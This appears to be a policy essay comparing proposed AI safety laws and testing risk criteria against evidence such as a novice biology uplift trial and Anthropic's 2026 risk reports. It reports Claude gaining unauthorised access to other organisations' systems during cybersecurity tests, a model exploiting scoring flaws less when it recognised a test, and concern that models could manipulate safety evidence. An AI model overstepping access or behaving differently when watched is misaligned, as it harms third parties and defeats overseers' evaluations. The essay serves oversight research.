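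Critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes its requirements for risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, which vary with the size of the developer. Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-sponsor, has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with two proposals from the same week. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

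The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet government standards. It would also let officials limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

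*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), a policy document with no named author or issuing body, proposes a common hazard scale. The standards agency NIST, the national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would define the levels and the safeguards for each. These bodies would have six months to publish the levels, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

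The document's proposal is modeled on biosafety levels and the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities. The department's categories rank facilities by how much harm an uncontrolled release could do, and neither system needs a probability of release. The document does not specify where the lines between AI levels would go. It proposes that the agencies test them against real incidents, which should help with the lower levels, but the highest can't be tested this way because there has been no AI catastrophe.

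| Text | Who sets the acceptable level | Who may inspect | What may follow from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Developer, with reasons | AI Office and outside evaluators | Fines or recall |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | No routine inspection | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer | New office in the state's financial regulator | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
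| Anthropic's draft | Congress sets the size of harm; a court judges the risk | Evaluators whom developers may pay | Court order to block the model |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | No binding federal standard | Independent organisations | Government may block the model |
| MONITOR Act | Regulator, through licensing | Independent organisations | No approval, so no release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government | Government staff inside the company | Commerce Secretary may block the model; liability for some harms |
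| November framework | Federal agencies | Federal examiners inside the company | Civil liability for defence contractors that hide or recklessly ignore risks |

Hashim and colleagues report that the White House, without waiting for Congress, has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Whether developers should choose the level

Developers know the most about their models and can revise a criterion within weeks when a new test or threat appears. A legislature may take years, and writing a number into a statute would not make the risk easier to estimate. Until someone can justify a number, there is a case for letting several companies try different criteria in public, so that regulators can see which ones work.

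A developer's interests differ from the public's, however, even if everybody at the company is honest. Suppose a release would earn a company $10 billion and might cause a catastrophe that costs the world $10 trillion. The company can lose no more than its own value, say $1 trillion, so it breaks even at a probability of 1%. If everyone else gains another $20 billion from the release, society breaks even at only 0.3%. But if everyone else gained more than $90 billion, society could reasonably accept more risk than the company would.

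Separate limits for each developer also don't control the total risk. The EU Code's drafters expected its rules on systemic risk to apply to between 5 and 15 companies. If 15 companies each accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the total is about 1 in 670. If one of them accepts 1 in 100 instead, it creates about seven times as much risk as the other 14 combined. The EU Code requires each developer to judge the overall risk from its own model, but doesn't require any developer to calculate the combined risk from all of them.

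Brundage (2026) finds that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. This makes it harder to defend letting companies set the acceptable level of risk. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards. In its letter, published by ARI (2026), the coalition argues that companies have not been fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models.

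Better evidence would not answer the separate objection about consent, since people who never use a model could die in an epidemic that it helped to cause. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee conclude that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. The first gap they list in Britain's rules is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds.

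In British nuclear safety, Parliament sets a general duty to reduce risk, the regulator publishes risk figures, and the operator supplies the evidence. A similar division of responsibility for AI would let elected politicians decide how cautious to be and leave technical thresholds to a regulator that can update them. This arrangement would work only if the regulator had enough expertise to reject a developer's argument. Under SAFE, government staff would at least see the evidence at first hand, while an office that relied on developers' reports might not.

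Even an accountable government answers only to its own voters. The British committee notes that companies in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A risk limit set by the US government would therefore also determine the risk to people in Britain, who cannot vote in US elections. The committee wants Britain to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international convention on AI safety.

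## Testing each form of criterion against one developer's evidence

Whoever sets the acceptable level of risk, somebody then has to compare a developer's evidence with it. Five questions show how much a criterion would constrain that comparison:

1. Could the evidence lead to the verdict "not met"?
2. Would two competent checkers, working separately, reach the same verdict?
3. Can they see the raw evidence, or only the developer's summary?
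4. Is the criterion tied to harm, so that meeting it makes a catastrophe less likely?
5. Could the developer turn a fail into a pass by changing the measurement and leaving the model as it is?

The answers depend on the evidence developers can actually produce, which is messier than most criteria assume.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial whose outcome virologists and other forecasters had predicted poorly. The 153 novices were mostly undergraduates from around Boston, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. A random 77 of them could use language models, which had no filters to block dangerous biology. All the participants worked alone on tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, and they used a virus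 not known to cause disease.

Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true ratio were 2.62 and 6.6% of novices succeeded with the internet alone, about 17% would succeed with AI, an uplift of nearly 11 percentage points.

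Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates than they found, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the low rate they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A developer could truthfully report that such a trial found no significant benefit from AI, but the trial would probably have had the same result even if AI had doubled the odds.

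Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. The group with AI did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When growing human cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was significant, at 80% and 63%. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

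After the laboratory work had ended, they also cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because of constraints in the experiment. The analysts did not yet know which group had produced which samples, so they could not have chosen the new figure to favour either group. A developer that made the same change after seeing the results could pick whichever figure gave the verdict it wanted, and only dated records would show when it made the change.

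It is hard to say how far the result applies to a real attack. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and some of their tasks were simplified. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The models tested are also long out of date, and Anthropic now treats its leading models as able to significantly help people with basic training.

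### The gap in Anthropic's safeguards

Most of a developer's evidence comes from its own records. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic put the acceleration of AI research at less than a factor of two. The report also covers biological and chemical weapons and "misalignment", meaning models that act against their developer's intentions. In the part on weapons, Anthropic disclosed a failure that had lasted eleven months.

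The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people with access generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations for review. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic conceded that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors, for instance as a red-teamer.

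Anthropic later had a model scan everything the contractors and its own staff had written on the affected systems. The scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Nearly 350 red-teaming transcripts went unread. By the rule of three, finding no problems in a sample of 30 cannot rule out problems in up to about a tenth of all the red-teaming transcripts. This matters because an attacker hired as a red-teamer would have had a plausible reason to ask about weapons.

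Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real risk. Even so, it changed its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown gaps exist. Its February report did not cover these platforms, so an outsider could have checked every claim in it against the cited evidence and still missed the problem.

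The ratings are also hard to check because they are only words. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating too, from "very low" to "low", because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", and senior staff disagreed about the change. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz leaned towards "medium" but did not think the words had strict definitions. Without a stated boundary between the ratings, no one can establish which is right.

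Anthropic did give numbers for new kinds of biological weapon, which Mowshowitz sets out. Each hostile group has a 1% to 10% chance of trying to develop one, each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of success, and a finished weapon has a 5% to 20% chance of use in a decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per group per decade. The overall range he reports, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, would fit about ten such groups.

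The two ends of that range differ by a factor of 400. Even the lower end, equivalent to 1 in 200,000 a year, is five times a limit of 1 in a million. But the figures seem to cover the whole threat, so they do not show how much of it Claude adds.

### What the outside reviewers could see

METR has reviewed parts of both of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports. It found the February report's evidence on automated research inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low, because tests and experience since the model's release supported that conclusion. From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a "no", a mistake that readers could not have found from Anthropic's summary alone.

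Reviewers' access varied a lot, even between two sections of Anthropic's August report that METR reviewed. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewing for METR, used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but the company redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the section on automated research, METR also received extensive private data. Anthropic could redact private information from that review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

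Preparing for a review can itself uncover incidents. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search had missed a set of transcripts that staff found in August while gathering material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

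### Models that recognise a test

A test is a poor guide to a model's behaviour if the model recognises the test and acts differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In its August assessment, Anthropic listed as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Mowshowitz describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of one model to exploit flaws in how its work was scored. The model did so significantly less often when the researchers presented the task as a test for that behaviour. He also argues that evaluation awareness undermines tests much more if a model is dangerous, because a dangerous model has more reason to behave well when it thinks it is being tested.

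Suppose a dangerous model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. Then 10,000 clean tests count as only 1,000, and the upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, clean results can't bound that rate, however many there are.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments. Developers should then carefully consider whether the systems have manipulated the key evidence.

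### Arguments and frameworks on paper

Because no single test is conclusive, developers are turning to safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used them. In a safety case for advanced AI, the developer usually argues that the model cannot cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it.

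Anthropic's argument about misalignment has much the same form, with eight main claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false.

Setting the claims out separately lets a critic attack the weak ones. Mowshowitz accepts the claim about covert capabilities for now, but rejects the claim that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from undetected, widespread misalignment, because people are unlikely to have dealt with a problem they haven't detected. He finds several other claims weak too, but still thinks a near-term catastrophe is unlikely. The form of the argument does not determine how many claims must fail before a reviewer should reject the conclusion.

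Developers' published frameworks contain little that a reviewer can use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria taken from practice in other risky industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most scored close to zero for searching for risks nobody had identified. Such a search might have found the contractor platforms earlier.

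These grades measure what companies have promised in writing, which may be more or less than what they do. The graders work at SaferAI and used a standard that one of them helped write, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. But they published a reason for each of the 780 scores, so a company can dispute any of them. The grades predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

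### An invented dossier

The evidence from real developers is too incomplete to test every form of criterion against it. The following dossier is therefore invented, but each item resembles something that developers or researchers have produced.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Uplift trial with safeguards off, 200 novices in each group | 10 succeed with the internet alone and 18 with the model as well |
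| 10,000 red-team attempts to get dangerous help past the safeguards | None succeeds |
| 20 experts' best estimates of the yearly probability that the model leads to 1,000 deaths or more | 17 answer 1 in 100,000 or less; the others answer 1 in 20,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 100 |
| Monitoring of users for one year | The system flags 2,000 conversations. Staff read 500 at random and find 3 people who seem to want a weapon. The system catches 60% of planted test conversations |

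Suppose that a regulator considers five possible criteria for releasing this model.

### "No significant help to novices"

In the trial, 5% of novices succeeded without the model and 9% with it. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 12% of the time. The difference is not significant by the usual 5% standard, so a statistician could say the developer meets the criterion. But the success rate was nearly twice as high with the model, and a biosecurity official might well call that significant help.

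The statistical reading also rewards weak evidence, which gives developers a reason to run the smallest trial the regulator will accept. With the same success rates but 2,000 people in each group, the difference would be highly significant and the developer would fail. With 20 in each group, the developer would almost certainly pass.

### "Upper 95% bound on uplift below 10 percentage points"

This criterion reverses that incentive, because a small trial leaves a high upper bound. If p₁ and p₀ are the success rates with and without the model, and n is the number of people in each group, the bound is approximately

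(p₁ − p₀) + 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n]

For the dossier, the bound is 4.0 + 5.0 = 9.0 percentage points, so the developer meets the criterion. With 100 people in each group and the same rates, the bound would be 11.1 points and the developer would fail. Two checkers with the same data and formula will get the same answer.

They may still disagree about which people to count. Suppose that 30 people in each group dropped out. The figure of 9.0 counts them as failures, as Hong and colleagues did in their main analysis. Leaving them out changes the rates to 10 in 170 and 18 in 170 and raises the bound to 10.5 points. Either choice is defensible, so the regulator has to require one before the trial.

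The choice of task makes even more difference. If a task is so hard that nobody in either group can finish it, a trial of this size rules out an uplift of more than about 1.5 points, even if the model would be a great help with everything short of the last step. Hong and colleagues' trial shows the same effect with real data. The formula gives an upper bound of about 6 points for finishing all three core tasks and about 29 for growing cells. (Starting from the published ratio for the core tasks gave nearly 11 points, which would fail. The two methods disagree because so few people succeeded.)

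The 10-point limit is only loosely related to harm, because the trial cannot measure how many novices would try to cause a catastrophe.

### "Annual probability of 1,000 deaths below 1 in a million"

This criterion limits the harm itself, so the checker needs a risk model:

yearly risk = attackers × chance of passing the safeguards × uplift × chance that a success kills 1,000 people

Two analysts fill it in from the same dossier.

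| Factor | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attackers a year | 1 | 20 |
| Chance that each gets past the safeguards | 0.03% | 3% |
| Uplift | 4 points | 9 points |
| Chance that a success kills 1,000 people | 1% | 10% |
| **Yearly risk** | **About 1 in 8 million** | **About 1 in 185** |

B estimates the number of attackers from the monitoring. Three suspicious people in a quarter of the flagged conversations suggests 12 in all of them. The system catches only 60% of such conversations, so the total is about 20. A thinks those people were probably curious students and assumes one serious attacker a year.

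A and B both use the rule of three to put an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the chance that the safeguards fail in any one attempt. A assumes that an attacker tries once, and B assumes a hundred attempts. For uplift, A uses the trial's central estimate and B uses its upper bound. The last row of inputs is guesswork for both, because the dossier has no evidence on it.

The developer meets the criterion by a factor of eight on A's figures and misses it by a factor of 5,400 on B's. The two results differ by a factor of 45,000, and the trial accounts for a factor of only 2.25. The rest comes from A's and B's different figures for how many people attack, how often they try and what happens if they succeed. More testing would not help much. To meet the criterion on B's figures through red-teaming alone, the developer would need about 54 million attempts without a success.

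The quality of the attempts matters as well as their number, because a clean record against mediocre attackers would falsely reassure either analyst. Mowshowitz observes that Britain's AI Security Institute seemed much better at finding ways past Anthropic's safeguards than the company's other sources.

Suppose this developer has a gap like Anthropic's, and one attacker in ten could get a job that gives access to the model with its filters off. The chance of getting past the safeguards is then at least 10%, whatever the red team found. Even on A's other assumptions, the yearly risk rises to about 1 in 25,000, or 40 times the limit. The 10,000 failed attempts are still good evidence about the filters, but they don't apply to people whose conversations never pass through them.

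### "Panel's 90th percentile below 1 in 10,000"

With 20 experts, the 90th percentile lies between the 18th and 19th answers when they are sorted from lowest to highest. Here those answers are 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,000. Common spreadsheet software has two standard formulas for calculating a value between them. The developer passes with the formula that takes the value a tenth of the way from the lower answer to the higher, about 1 in 10,500, but fails with the one that takes the value nine-tenths of the way, about 1 in 2,200.

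The regulator might instead use the 90th percentile of the experts' combined uncertainty. The developer would then pass only if the panel's average probability that the risk is above 1 in 10,000 is no more than 10%. If the two most worried experts are certain that it is, and the other 18 each allow a 1% chance, the average is (2 + 0.18)/20, or 10.9%, and the developer narrowly fails. Replacing one of the two worried experts with a typical member of the panel would lower the average to about 6%, and the developer would pass.

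A regulator can fix the formula and the method for choosing panel members in advance, but it is harder to ensure that the experts have the information they need. A panel that read Anthropic's February report would have had no reason to ask about the contractor platforms, so its estimates of residual risk would have left them out. An outsider could inspect every answer the panel gave and still not find the omission.

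### "A strong argument accepted by an independent reviewer"

Under this criterion, the developer submits the whole dossier with an argument that the model gives novices little help, the safeguards stop those who try to get more, and monitoring catches the rest. If the reviewer asks which users the monitoring doesn't cover and the developer cannot answer, the reviewer should refuse to accept the argument until the developer can. The other four criteria give nobody a reason to ask this question, although gaps in monitoring might affect the risk more than anything in the trial.

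The criterion depends on the quality of the reviewer and the terms of the review. One ambiguity is whether the reviewer must find the argument strong or only agree that the risk is very low. METR rejected the February report's argument but accepted its conclusion, so Anthropic would have failed the first version and passed the second. The stricter version seems better, because a developer that is right about one model without having shown why may be wrong about the next.

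A developer can also approach several reviewers until one accepts its argument. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of accepting a weak argument, a developer that approaches three independently has a 66% chance of finding at least one who accepts it. This is worse if the developer can veto publication, since the public might never hear about the refusals. Since April, Anthropic has required its Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval for the reviewers the company proposes, which makes it harder to select a lenient one. Publishing the terms of each review, as METR does, at least lets readers see how much the reviewer could examine.

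### The verdicts

| Criterion | Verdict on the dossier | Could the developer fail? | Would two checkers agree? | Can they see the raw evidence? | Tied to harm? | Could a changed measurement rescue it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No significant help to novices | Met statistically; doubtful in plain English | Yes, if the trial is large enough | No | Yes, with access to trial records | Loosely | Yes: a smaller trial |
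| Upper bound on uplift below 10 points | Met, at 9.0 | Yes | Yes, with a fixed plan of analysis | Yes, with access to trial records | Loosely | Yes: a harder task |
| 1,000 deaths below 1 in a million a year | Met at 1 in 8 million, or missed at 1 in 185 | Only on some assumptions | No | There is none for some inputs | Directly | Yes: different assumptions |
| Panel's 90th percentile below 1 in 10,000 | Met at 1 in 10,500, or missed at 1 in 2,200 | Yes | Yes, with a fixed formula | Answers and reasons only | Directly, if the experts are right | Yes: a different panel |
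| Strong argument accepted by a reviewer | Not met until the developer explains what monitoring misses | Yes, if the reviewer is free to refuse | Not reliably | Depends on the terms | Depends on the argument | Yes: a different reviewer |

A developer that could choose its criterion after seeing the dossier could announce a pass on any of the first four. The limit on uplift would be hard to manipulate if the regulator chose the criterion beforehand, along with the task, the trial size and how to count people who drop out. Fixing the inputs to the risk model in advance would make A and B agree on a probability, but they would have no better evidence that it was right.
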